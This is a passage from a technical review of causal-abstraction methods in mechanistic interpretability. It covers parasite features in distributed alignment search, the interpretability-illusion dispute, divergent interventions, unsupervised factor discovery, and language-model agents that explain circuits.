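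The deliberately absurd candidate algorithm chooses "is" after a masculine subject and "are" after a feminine one. To make it fit, the alignment map selects a direction at 45 degrees to both the gender neuron and the direction for grammatical number.

The paper gives no values, but suppose the number direction is −0.5 for singular subjects and 0.5 for plural ones, and the model chooses "are" whenever the value is positive. If we write each state as (gender, number), "the man" is (−1, −0.5) and "the woman" is (1, −0.5). Replacing the man's coordinate along the 45-degree direction with the woman's adds 1 to both values, which gives (0, 0.5). The number value is now positive, so the model continues "The man next to the counter" with "are".

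Swapping the gender neuron alone would have no effect, because no later layer uses it. Swapping the number direction alone would also have no effect, because both subjects are singular. Only swapping along a direction that combines the two has an effect, and the linear map provides that direction.

The absurd algorithm doesn't pass every test, though. If both the base and the source have a feminine subject, the swap changes nothing, so the model still answers "is" where the algorithm predicts "are". With equal numbers of all four combinations of gender, the IIA is 75%. Sutter and colleagues' experiment on this task required the answer to stay the same when the two subjects had the same gender, instead of using the algorithm's prediction. A researcher who first checked whether the model solves the task would reject the gender algorithm immediately. That check doesn't help when the model does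 solve the task, as in Sutter and colleagues' experiment on addition.

### When a linear map can make the connection

Sutter and colleagues define a discriminative direction as one that separates inputs by some property. Every input with the property has a coordinate above some threshold d along this direction, and every input without it has a coordinate below −d. They define a steering direction as one that changes the output. The network behaves one way whenever the state's coordinate along this direction is above a threshold t, and another way whenever it is below −t. A parasite feature is a variable for which the alignment map uses a difference along the discriminative direction to move the state along the steering direction, although the two directions operate independently in the network.

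When a linear map swaps a single coordinate, the new activations are

h′ = h(b) + (r · (h(s) − h(b))) w,

where h(b) and h(s) are the activations on the base and source. The vector r determines which difference between them counts, and w determines where the change goes. Under a rotation, r and w are the same vector of length 1. If the discriminative and steering directions are perpendicular, a rotation can then pass on at most half of a difference along the first to the second. In the example above, a gender difference of 2 moved the number value by 1.

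With other linear maps, r and w can differ, so the map can multiply the difference by a larger factor k. This factor has to be large enough that a swap between inputs with different properties always changes the output, and small enough that a swap between inputs with the same property never does. A suitable k exists if

(m + t) / 2d < gap / spread.

Here m is the largest distance of any state from zero along the steering direction, and the gap is the smallest distance between a state and a steering threshold. The spread is the largest difference along the discriminative direction between two inputs with the same property. For example, if d = 1, t = 1 and m = 3, k must be greater than 2. If the gap is 0.5 and the spread is 0.1, k must also be less than 5, so any k between 2 and 5 works.

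The proof also assumes that the network gives the algorithm's answers on ordinary runs, which doesn't hold in the gender example. It doesn't require any connection between the two directions, and unlike the theorem on unrestricted maps, it needs only a single linear function as its map.

A second theorem covers rotations. A rotation can't amplify a difference, so the theorem requires the two groups of inputs to be much further apart, with d greater than m + t. The numbers above don't meet this condition, since 1 is less than 4. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a rotation may still find a parasite feature when they fail.

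Sutter and colleagues' experiments use a class of maps that is broader than rotations but narrower than general linear maps. Each map rotates the whole layer, then applies an invertible linear function to the first two coordinates and leaves the others unchanged. The swap replaces only the first coordinate. In their implementation, the linear function scales the plane of the first two coordinates along two perpendicular axes, so it adds three adjustable numbers, one for the angle of the axes and two for the scaling factors.

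Those three numbers can have a large effect. Suppose the discriminative and steering directions lie along the two diagonals of the plane. A rotation passes on half of the difference between the groups. Tripling the length of the first diagonal and shrinking the second to a third of its length raises this to 4.5 times the difference.

### Gender and verbs, carries and sums

The first experiment tested the absurd gender rule on the language model Pythia-1B. Sutter and colleagues trained the maps on 400 pairs of sentences, tested them on 50 other pairs, and swapped activations at the last token of the subject. They measured how much a swap raised the odds of the intended verb form relative to the other form. The rotation had some effect on the verb, but the extended map controlled it more strongly.

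In Qwen2-1.5B, the best swap multiplied the odds by about 8 with a rotation and by about 17 with the extended map. In GPT-2 Medium, the figures were about 13 and 12, so the extra flexibility did not help. The paper leaves open whether the rotations in GPT-2 Medium had found parasite features. If they had, ordinary DAS would have the same problem.

The second experiment matters more because its hypothesis is plausible, unlike the idea that English verbs depend on the subject's gender. The hypothesis, from the MIB benchmark, is that a language model stores the carry when it adds two-digit numbers. For example, replacing the carry in 27 + 64 (the base) with the carry from 18 + 11 (the source) should change the answer from 91 to 81.

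Llama 3.1 8B solves more than 99% of such additions, but rotations had failed to find a carry variable in it. Sutter and colleagues trained their extended map at the last token on 34,400 pairs that the model solved correctly, and tested it on 1,000 others. With this map the swaps worked, most reliably at layer 20. A researcher could easily have reported that the model had a carry variable and that rotations were too weak to find it.

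They doubt this because the swaps also worked when the map was trained for a different target. They kept the task, layer and inputs, but trained the map so that changing the carry would change the answer by n, a number from 1 to 9, instead of by 10. With n = 3, for example, the swap above should give 88. The swaps succeeded at least 96.6% of the time for every n.

Each of these targets corresponds to an algorithm that adds correctly. Let c be the carry variable and c₀ the carry that the input really has. The algorithm outputs

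x + y + n(c − c₀).

On an ordinary run, c equals c₀ and the output is the correct sum, whatever n is. With n = 10, a swap has the effect that a real carry should have. The other nine algorithms give the variable a role that makes no sense in decimal addition, but they pass almost every test too. At most one of the ten can correctly describe what a single carry variable does at that layer. Requiring the map to be linear rules out some algorithms, because a linear map can't supply every nonlinear step, but an algorithm that the network doesn't use can still pass.

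### Evidence that the model does not use the variable

Passing for many values of n shows that a high score is weak evidence for the carry variable, but it doesn't rule the variable out. Sutter and colleagues ran two more tests.

In the first, they moved states to points across the two-dimensional plane that the map had learned and recorded how the output changed. For addition, one diagonal separated problems with a carry from those without, while moving along the other diagonal changed the answer by 10 in either direction. The original problems all lay in a region where the answer didn't change. The gender rule produced the same pattern. For real subject-verb agreement, sentences with singular subjects and those with plural subjects already lay in the regions that produce their own verb forms, so one direction could both separate the inputs and steer the output.

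The second test removed the plane from the model's activations at layer 20. If the model relied on this plane for the carry, it should have become worse at addition. Accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random planes left it at 99.12% on average, with a variation of about 0.13 points. The small drop is strong evidence that the model doesn't need the plane. The model may still use it, though, because the drop is slightly larger than random planes usually cause, and Sutter and colleagues note that language models can compensate for missing parts.

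The problem also appeared outside grammar and arithmetic, when Llama 3.1 8B judged the sentiment of sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding". The map learned to control the answer using whether the subject was food or entertainment, and it multiplied the odds of the intended judgement over the other by about 37. But swaps between two foods or two kinds of entertainment also shifted the odds, by a factor of about 4, so a researcher who tested those swaps would have had some warning.

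The weakest part of the account is the idea of two directions "operating independently". Sutter and colleagues define it informally and offer two conditions, either of which they think should usually be sufficient. The first is that the directions concern properties that are unrelated in the training data, such as a subject's gender and a verb's number. The second is that moving along the discriminative direction leaves the boundary between outputs along the steering direction unchanged. The first condition doesn't apply to addition, because a carry affects the tens digit. The case against the carry variable therefore rests on the geometry, the removal test and the other values of n. The model could still represent the carry in another form, perhaps a nonlinear one.

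They encourage researchers to try maps more flexible than rotations when simple maps fail, as long as the researchers check whether an apparent causal pathway is parasitic.

### The earlier dispute over dormant pathways

Researchers had already argued about a similar effect in DAS. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) called it an interpretability illusion. The illusory direction combines a disconnected direction, which differs between inputs but has no effect on the output, with a dormant one, which could change the output but hardly varies on ordinary inputs. Swapping values along the combined direction uses variation in the disconnected direction to activate the dormant one.

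They looked for this in GPT-2 Small, which can predict who receives something in a sentence with two names. If Mary and John go to a store and John then gives a bottle of milk to someone, the model predicts "Mary". Earlier work had found that the model uses a signal for whether the repeated name came first or second. Attention heads, which move information between tokens, write this signal into the residual stream, the running total of the outputs from every part of the model. The MLP in layer 8, a block of 3,072 neurons, seemed to contribute almost nothing.

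Makelov and colleagues used DAS to search for the name's position in both places. The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name (100% means it was removed completely) and how often the model switched to the other name.

| What the swap replaced | Reduction in preference | Answers that switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
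| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the part that the relevant later heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The direction in the MLP lost most of its effect without its disconnected part, and replacing the whole MLP slightly strengthened the correct answer. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect without its disconnected part, and they accepted it as a faithful representation of the name's position.

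Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the word "illusion". They argued that a network's activations vary in many directions and that there is no reason to expect the next layer to use all of them, so a good representation can have a disconnected part.

Their main example is a tiny network that Makelov and colleagues built to illustrate the illusion. It turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second value plus the third, which is x. Only the third value carries x to the output. But with base 1 and source 5, a swap along the direction that weights the first two values equally changes the hidden state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 5, matching the source. Makelov and colleagues regard this direction as illusory.

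Wu and colleagues applied the removal test to the direction that really carries the signal. Without its disconnected part, the direction kept only 20% of its effect, so the test would reject the right answer. This figure depends on not rescaling the shortened direction. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling it to length 1, as the original code does, would reduce the effect further, but the arithmetic shows that rescaling restores the full effect. It does the same for the illusory direction, because only one combination of the three values affects the output, and removing the disconnected part turns both directions into that combination. The test therefore can't identify the illusory direction in this network, which supports the reply's conclusion, although its calculation needs correcting.

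Makelov and colleagues had themselves called the distinction artificial in this small network, because rotating the hidden layer swaps the roles of the two directions. But they argued that in GPT-2 such a rotation would have to mix MLP and residual stream activations, which belong to separate parts of the model.

The two groups also disagreed about the experiment. Wu and colleagues consider an IIA of about 4% a failure to find the variable, so in their view there was no discovery that could be mistaken. In their own runs, DAS reached about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. They add that a large reduction in preference can mean very little, since a change in probability from 50.5% to 50.25% cuts the preference by about half. Makelov and colleagues address the low IIA in their paper, arguing that several parts of a model often contribute to one signal and that three parts with an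 effect of this size could together change the answer.

Makelov and colleagues found a stronger effect in a second experiment, where a swap along a trained direction made GPT-2 XL give the wrong location for a landmark. But they trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may represent only the rule "return the source's answer".

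Wu and colleagues are right that a disconnected part doesn't prove a mistake, and a researcher who compared IIA scores would have preferred the residual stream to the MLP. This defence doesn't work for the carry variable in Llama, which is doubtful but scored highly on new examples. Sutter and colleagues treat the earlier illusions as a special case of parasite features. A parasite feature's discriminative direction can affect other parts of the network, and its steering direction can be active on ordinary inputs.

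### Activations outside the natural range

A swap can also put a network into a state that no input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove that this is almost unavoidable when researchers combine coordinates from many inputs. Suppose the natural activations fill a circle of radius 1 centred on (0, 0). Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on its edge, but taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. Only a box whose sides line up with the coordinate axes avoids this.

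They found the same effect in practice with three methods, including Boundless DAS. Activations after an intervention differed more from natural activations than natural activations differed from each other.

Grant and colleagues consider only some of these divergences a problem. A change that doesn't affect the rest of the network is harmless to claims about the output. A divergence is pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway that happens to produce the predicted answer, or if it changes behaviour in a way the test doesn't cover. A change that doesn't affect the final output can still alter the layers in between, so it can be harmless to claims about the output but not to claims about those layers.

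Their remedy adds a term to the training loss that penalises swaps for moving activations away from the natural range. In the Alpaca price experiment, this reduced divergence without lowering the accuracy of the swaps. A second version, which penalises divergence only along directions that affect behaviour, improved results on unfamiliar inputs in small artificial tasks. They present it as a first step.

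The remedy would not necessarily catch a parasite feature. In the gender example, the swap produced the state (0, 0.5). The gender neuron never has the value 0 on these sentences, but this doesn't affect the output because no later layer uses the neuron. The value 0.5 on the number direction is normal for a plural subject. If we looked only at directions that affect the output, the state would seem normal. Sutter and colleagues note that in real models, too, a swap can lead to a state that the model often reaches, but from other inputs.

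### Comparing a swap with the whole state

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) propose comparing each learned swap with one that copies the entire state at the same place. Copying the entire state requires no training, so its effect comes from the network alone. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts push the output in the opposite direction.

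In GPT-2's MLP, for example, the DAS direction reduced the model's preference by 46.7%, while the whole MLP increased it by 8%. If these effects are additive, the rest of the MLP increased it by about 55%.

DAS often produces such an excess because its cross-entropy loss keeps rewarding a larger effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that DAS had a larger effect than copying the whole state in most places inside the networks they tested, including some where the whole-state copy had no significant effect. Most of the excess disappeared when they instead trained DAS to aim for the effect that the network itself produces. Even the direction in the residual stream that Makelov and colleagues accepted as faithful had a larger effect than the whole stream, so an excess doesn't by itself show that a variable is false.

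This comparison would expose the gender feature, because copying the woman's entire state into the man's sentence leaves the number value at −0.5 and the verb stays singular. But it would miss the illusory direction in the three-value network, because copying the whole hidden state also gives an output of 5. The layer does carry the signal, but along a different direction.

The comparison is also harder to use when the expected answer belongs to neither input. In the addition example, the swap should change the answer from 91 to 81, while copying everything from the source would produce the source's answer, 29. For a variable like this, the check that cast doubt on the carry is more informative. It involves training the same kind of map to give the variable an effect it could not plausibly have, and seeing whether the swaps still succeed.

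## Learning the algorithm from the network

Distributed alignment search and the checks on its results both need a researcher to name a variable. Many descriptions fit the same activations, so a method that starts from the network has to narrow the possibilities in another way. Each of these methods relies on an assumption about what a good description looks like, and most still need a person or a language model to interpret the result.

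### A few factors between many neurons

Saulus and colleagues learn the high-level model from recordings of a network's neurons. Their method, unsupervised causal abstraction discovery (UCAD), assumes that neurons influence one another only through a small number of hidden variables called latent factors. Earlier neurons determine each factor's value, which then influences later neurons. If this is true, the factors can serve as the variables of the high-level model, so researchers don't have to propose them.

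The small table below, which is not from the paper, illustrates this. Its rows are three earlier neurons, its columns are three later ones, and a 1 means that the row's neuron influences the column's.

| | X4 | X5 | X6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| X2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Two factors account for the whole table. Z1 takes input from X1 and X2 and influences X4 and X5, while Z2 takes input from X2 and X3 and influences X5 and X6. If A is the table, then

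A = Q ⋄ Rᵀ, with Q = [1 0; 1 1; 0 1] and Rᵀ = [1 1 0; 0 1 1].

Semicolons separate rows. Q lists the links from neurons to factors, and Rᵀ lists those from factors to neurons. The symbol ⋄ is the Boolean product, in which an entry is 1 if at least one factor links the two neurons. X2 reaches X5 through both factors, so ordinary multiplication would give 2, but the Boolean product gives 1. The Boolean rank of A is the smallest number of factors that can reproduce A, which in this case is two. UCAD assumes that this rank is low.

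Saulus and colleagues prove that when a system has this structure, the model made of the factors alone is a causal abstraction of the neurons. In the example, Z1 still depends on X2 after X1 is fixed, so the matching intervention on the high-level model changes how Z1 responds to its causes. In DAS, by contrast, a swap gives a variable a new value.

### Anchors and what they identify

The same table can be factorised in more than one way. Suppose neuron a influences c and d, while neuron b influences only d. One factor could carry a's influence on both c and d, and a second could carry b's influence on d. Alternatively, the first factor could carry only a's influence on c, and the second could carry the influence of both a and b on d.

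The anchor assumption rules out such cases by requiring each factor to have at least one neuron that feeds no other factor (an in-anchor) and at least one that no other factor influences (an out-anchor). In the first explanation, d receives input from both factors, so the second factor has no out-anchor. In the second explanation, a feeds both factors, so the first factor has no in-anchor.

In the table with six neurons, X1 and X3 are in-anchors, and X4 and X6 are out-anchors. The in-anchors stand out because their rows contain no smaller non-empty row. The row for X2 contains every 1 in the row for X1, so X2 can't be an in-anchor. Saulus and colleagues prove that under the anchor assumption the factorisation is unique except for the order of the factors. The researcher doesn't need to know in advance which neurons are the anchors.

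The factors' values are only partly determined. A factor for "the number is even" could use 1 for yes or 1 for no, and any other one-to-one recoding would work too. If each factor is a weighted sum of neurons plus a constant, the only recodings still possible are rescaling and shifting its values.

Saulus and colleagues consider anchors fairly reasonable in large systems and compare them to marker genes, which can identify a type of cell. The two-neuron network for "p and q" is a counterexample because both hidden neurons depend on both inputs, so neither is an anchor for p or for q. The table of influences therefore contains only ones. A single factor reproduces that table, so UCAD can fit it without separating p from q. DAS solves this problem with a rotation, but UCAD relies on individual neurons to distinguish the factors.

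### Training on predictions instead of labels

UCAD trains by predicting neurons from one another. It maximises

S = E[ Σ log p(xⱼ | parents of xⱼ) ],

where xⱼ is the activation of neuron j and its parents are the neurons that influence it in the learned graph. The sum leaves out any neuron that the researcher has fixed by an intervention. The average covers recorded runs with and without interventions. Unlike the loss in DAS, this objective contains no expected outputs from a candidate algorithm.

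At each step, UCAD samples a graph in which each neuron is an input to, an output of, or unconnected to each factor. It computes the factors from their input neurons, predicts the output neurons from the factors, and adjusts the graph and the functions to improve the predictions. The graph cannot contain cycles, so in a layered network a factor's inputs must come from earlier layers than its outputs. Every factor must also have anchors, and the number of links must stay below a limit.

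Saulus and colleagues prove that the possible error of the learned abstraction shrinks as the predictions improve, as long as the learned functions can't change arbitrarily fast. This result connects the training objective to causal abstraction, but the researcher still has to choose the number of factors, and the theory assumes that this number is correct.

### How well the factors match known ones

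The first tests used simulated systems with 16 to 128 variables and three to eight known factors. Saulus and colleagues built anchors into every system. For each system, they trained dozens of models and kept the one that best predicted validation data. They paired its learned factors with the true ones and averaged the correlations between them. An average of 1 means perfect recovery.

The average correlation was 0.83 across 13 settings in which a perfect score was possible. Random rotations of the learned factors, which mix them together, served as a comparison. In one setting with 64 variables, the learned factors scored 0.93 and the mixed ones 0.64 to 0.69, so UCAD had found the individual factors as well as the space they span. In another setting, with 16 variables, the learned factors scored only 0.73, not much more than the 0.62 to 0.68 for the mixed ones. When the functions into and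 out of the factors were both nonlinear, the average correlation fell to 0.63, though a measure that allows for nonlinear recodings gave 0.70 to 0.79. Recovery is therefore often incomplete even when the assumptions hold.

The test on trained networks used divisibility by 6. A person would check whether the last digit is even and whether the digits add up to a multiple of 3. Saulus and colleagues trained five networks, each with three hidden layers of 32 neurons, on numbers below one million. They recorded the 96 hidden activations on ordinary runs and on runs with one neuron held fixed, then trained UCAD with three factors.

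The table shows how strongly the best-matching factor tracked each concept, averaged over the five networks. The second measure also detects nonlinear relationships.

| Concept | Linear correlation | Nonlinear dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Divisible by 2 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Divisible by 3 | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| Divisible by 6 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Sum of the digits | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Divisible by 5 (control) | 0.06 | 0.14 |
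| Divisible by 7 (control) | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Divisible by 11 (control) | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The evidence is strong for a factor that tracks divisibility by 2, but much weaker for the rest of the expected algorithm. Every multiple of 6 is even, so a factor that tracked only divisibility by 2 would have a correlation of 0.45 with divisibility by 6. The measured 0.37 is therefore not evidence of a separate variable. Divisibility by 3 has a higher nonlinear score than the irrelevant divisibility by 5, but the same linear correlation.

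Saulus and colleagues also report an average nonlinear score of 0.72 for the relevant concepts. This is hard to reconcile with their individual scores, which average at most about 0.6 when each of the three factors is matched to a different concept. The individual scores are safer to rely on.

It is also unclear how much the low-rank assumption reveals about these networks. Every neuron feeds every neuron in the next layer, so two factors are enough to reproduce the wiring between the three layers, whatever the network computes. The restriction comes from each factor carrying a single number, because 32 neurons can't normally pass all their information through one number. The published limit also allows at most 57 links between the 96 neurons and three factors, which leaves at least 39 neurons unconnected. The learned model therefore summarizes only part of the network.

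A person must still interpret the factors. Saulus and colleagues compared them with divisibility by 2, 3 and 6 and with the digit sum because those are the steps a person would expect. They point out that weak agreement might mean that the network uses another strategy, such as a shortcut that works only up to one million, or that UCAD failed. The most helpful test would be to change a factor and see whether the network's answer changes as predicted, but they leave this for future work.

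Unlike DAS, though, UCAD can return a factor that matches none of the researcher's concepts, which is at least a reason to look for a new concept.

### Circuits and sparse dictionaries

Researchers who start from a circuit assume instead that the network's own components, such as attention heads and MLP blocks, are useful units whose roles a person can describe. Software can find the circuit, but people still do most of the work of explaining what it does.

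A component may not have a single role. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, by Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), re-examines an attention head in the language model Pythia-160M that earlier researchers had called a "previous-token head", one that attends to the token just before the current one. On 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention only 42% of the time. The label describes something the head often does, but a causal model built on it would be wrong about many inputs.

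Sparse dictionaries divide a layer's activations into features without relying on the network's own components. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a large set of features, on the assumption that only a few are active at a time. The researcher doesn't supply the features, but they have to be named afterwards, now often by a language model that looks for a pattern in the tokens that activate each one.

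The features also depend on the size of the dictionary. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* explains that a concept with one feature in a small dictionary may have several more specific features in a larger one. For example, a small dictionary might have a single feature for numbers, while a larger one might have separate features for dates and prices. Both could rebuild the activations well, so the choice of size helps determine the decomposition.

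A dictionary supplies possible variables but no mechanisms. In the task with four items, a feature might be active whenever the first two items match. A researcher could use it as B1 in the pairwise algorithm or as the first variable in the direct one. Either way, the researcher would still need interventions to find out how the network combines it with anything else.

### When a learned block keeps its meaning

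Some newer dictionaries learn groups of directions, called blocks, instead of single directions. The visual concepts they recover typically span two to four dimensions. Two training runs may find the same block but use different coordinates inside it. If a researcher works out what a block means in one run, does that meaning carry over to the other?

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, published in October 2026, identifies exactly which invertible changes of coordinates preserve causal abstractions in which each concept has its own block. Any invertible change within a block preserves them, even a nonlinear one, and so does moving coordinates to new positions if the researcher tracks which ones belong together. Every other invertible change breaks at least one causal abstraction that could be built on those blocks.

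The paper's main example has two blocks, which hold the values x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1. We can replace x₁ with y₁, which is 1 when x₁ and x₂ differ and 0 when they are equal. This change is invertible, but setting x₁ to 0 now means copying x₂ into y₁. An intervention that used to set one coordinate to a constant now sets a coordinate to a value that depends on another. The same thing happened when the direct algorithm was re-described as the pairwise one.

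Mixing blocks doesn't always break an abstraction. If a concept depends only on whether two coordinates differ, flipping both whenever a coordinate in another block is 1 leaves the concept unchanged. The theorem identifies the class of changes that are safe for every possible abstraction, so a change outside that class may still preserve a particular abstraction.

The paper also includes a small experiment with simulated data, in which the researchers trained a reference autoencoder and ten others. Four of the ten rebuilt the data accurately enough to use. The researchers changed one concept in the reference model by editing its block, then transferred the edit to those four models. Their outputs were close to the simulator's for the same change, with a normalised error of at most 0.012, compared with about 0.008 when the four models rebuilt their inputs without the edit.

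This makes learned blocks more useful as variables, because their meaning doesn't have to depend on arbitrary details of one training run. But the theorem takes the blocks, the concepts and the match between them as given. In the experiment, the match came from labelled examples.

### Comparing networks without naming their algorithm

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a test for whether two networks run the same algorithm, even if nobody knows what that algorithm is. The paper counts two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

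Listing every such network would be impossible, so they sample some. They alter components outside the first network's circuit, which should leave its algorithm unchanged, and do the same with the second. They then test whether each network's activations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. Two sets of activations are close if a linear function can convert one into the other with little error.

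If the networks share an algorithm, a network's own variant should be closer only about half of the time, which gives a score, called congruity, of 1. If they don't, its own variant should be closer nearly always, which gives a congruity of 0.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks that decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for the task, four based on sorting and two on counting, and built 100 networks for each. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. Average congruity was 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and counting networks.

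They then compared language models on the task of predicting which of two people receives something. Earlier research had found that GPT-2 models use one circuit for this task and Pythia models use another. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, although two of the Pythia models looked more like GPT-2 models than expected. A researcher who explains a small Pythia model would therefore have some reason to apply the explanation to one many times larger.

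The method can also relate a task to a simpler one, even when nobody can write an algorithm for the harder task. For example, GPT-2's activations resembled those it uses to identify parts of speech more closely when it was predicting closing brackets or sentence-ending punctuation than they did for tokens in general.

This approach doesn't require researchers to state an algorithm, but they do need a circuit to know which components can change without affecting the computation. It also assumes that linear similarity between activations reflects similarity between algorithms. Even a perfect result shows only that two networks match, so someone still has to interpret one of them.

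The test might also reveal gaps in a list of candidate algorithms. A researcher could build a network to run each one and compare these networks with the trained network. Low congruity with all of them would suggest that the list omits the trained network's algorithm, which high IIA scores can't show. This inference would be tentative, because networks can also differ in how they encode the same variables.

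### Hypotheses from language models

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) presents HyVE, a system that uses a language model to propose and test explanations of a circuit, one component at a time. The language model examines the component's activations, proposes a role for it, and predicts what an intervention should do if the proposal is right. It then writes and runs code for the intervention. If the prediction fails, it proposes a different role.

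Khan and colleagues tested HyVE on 84 small transformers trained to follow known programs for tasks such as counting, sorting and matching. They gave the system each circuit, and it had to explain 163 components in total. The table shows its success rates with four language models.

| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3 Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right one of five general roles | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
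| Quality of the component's description | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Identified the circuit's task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The scores in the first row are less impressive than they look, because 72 of the 163 components have the same role and a system that always chose it would score 44%. Describing the components is a harder test. Two language models graded each description as wrong, partly right or right, and the lower grade counted, so scores below 0.6 mean that many descriptions contained mistakes. With the stronger models, the first hypothesis usually fitted the observations. More of the failures came later, from incomplete tests, faulty code or hypotheses that the system never confirmed or ruled out.

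HyVE also worked on a circuit that Llama 3 8B uses to add three numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained eight of the circuit's ten components correctly, while GPT-5.4 explained six correctly and three partly.

Haklay and colleagues built a similar agent with Claude Opus 4.1 and compared its explanations of six circuits with those researchers had published. The agent proposed three to five hypotheses in each round and used its tools about 14 times per component. Its explanations often agreed with the published ones, but it did no better overall than the same model given a fixed set of experimental results and one attempt.

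Agreement with published work is also ambiguous evidence. Haklay and colleagues found signs that the model had memorised the findings for at least one task and could guess others from superficial cues. An agent that recalls a known explanation adds no new candidates. The disagreements are more encouraging, because the agent's experiments raised the doubts about the "previous-token" head.

These systems do not yet give DAS new candidate algorithms to test. They describe components of a circuit that someone else has found, and neither produces the complete causal model, with variables and mechanisms, that DAS needs. HyVE does summarise how the components work together, but Khan and colleagues graded only whether it had identified the task. The benchmark's correct answers also come from programs that people wrote, so a high score is evidence that an agent can recover a human-written algorithm,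 but not that it can find one people would miss.

A language model could still help by writing dozens of programs for the four-item task. A researcher could turn each into a causal model and run DAS on it. Someone who had thought only of comparing pairs might then test the counting algorithm too. This would probably work best on tasks that people already understand, because language models learn largely from what people have written. It would help much less with protein folding. Testing more algorithms also makes it more likely that some will fit by accident, and Méloux and colleagues found several perfect fits even among formulas for XOR.

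Better proposals therefore need better tests inside the network. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, current mechanistic tools give interpretability agents no clear gains, and some agents rely on the model's behaviour alone, which can't distinguish the pairwise algorithm from the counting one.
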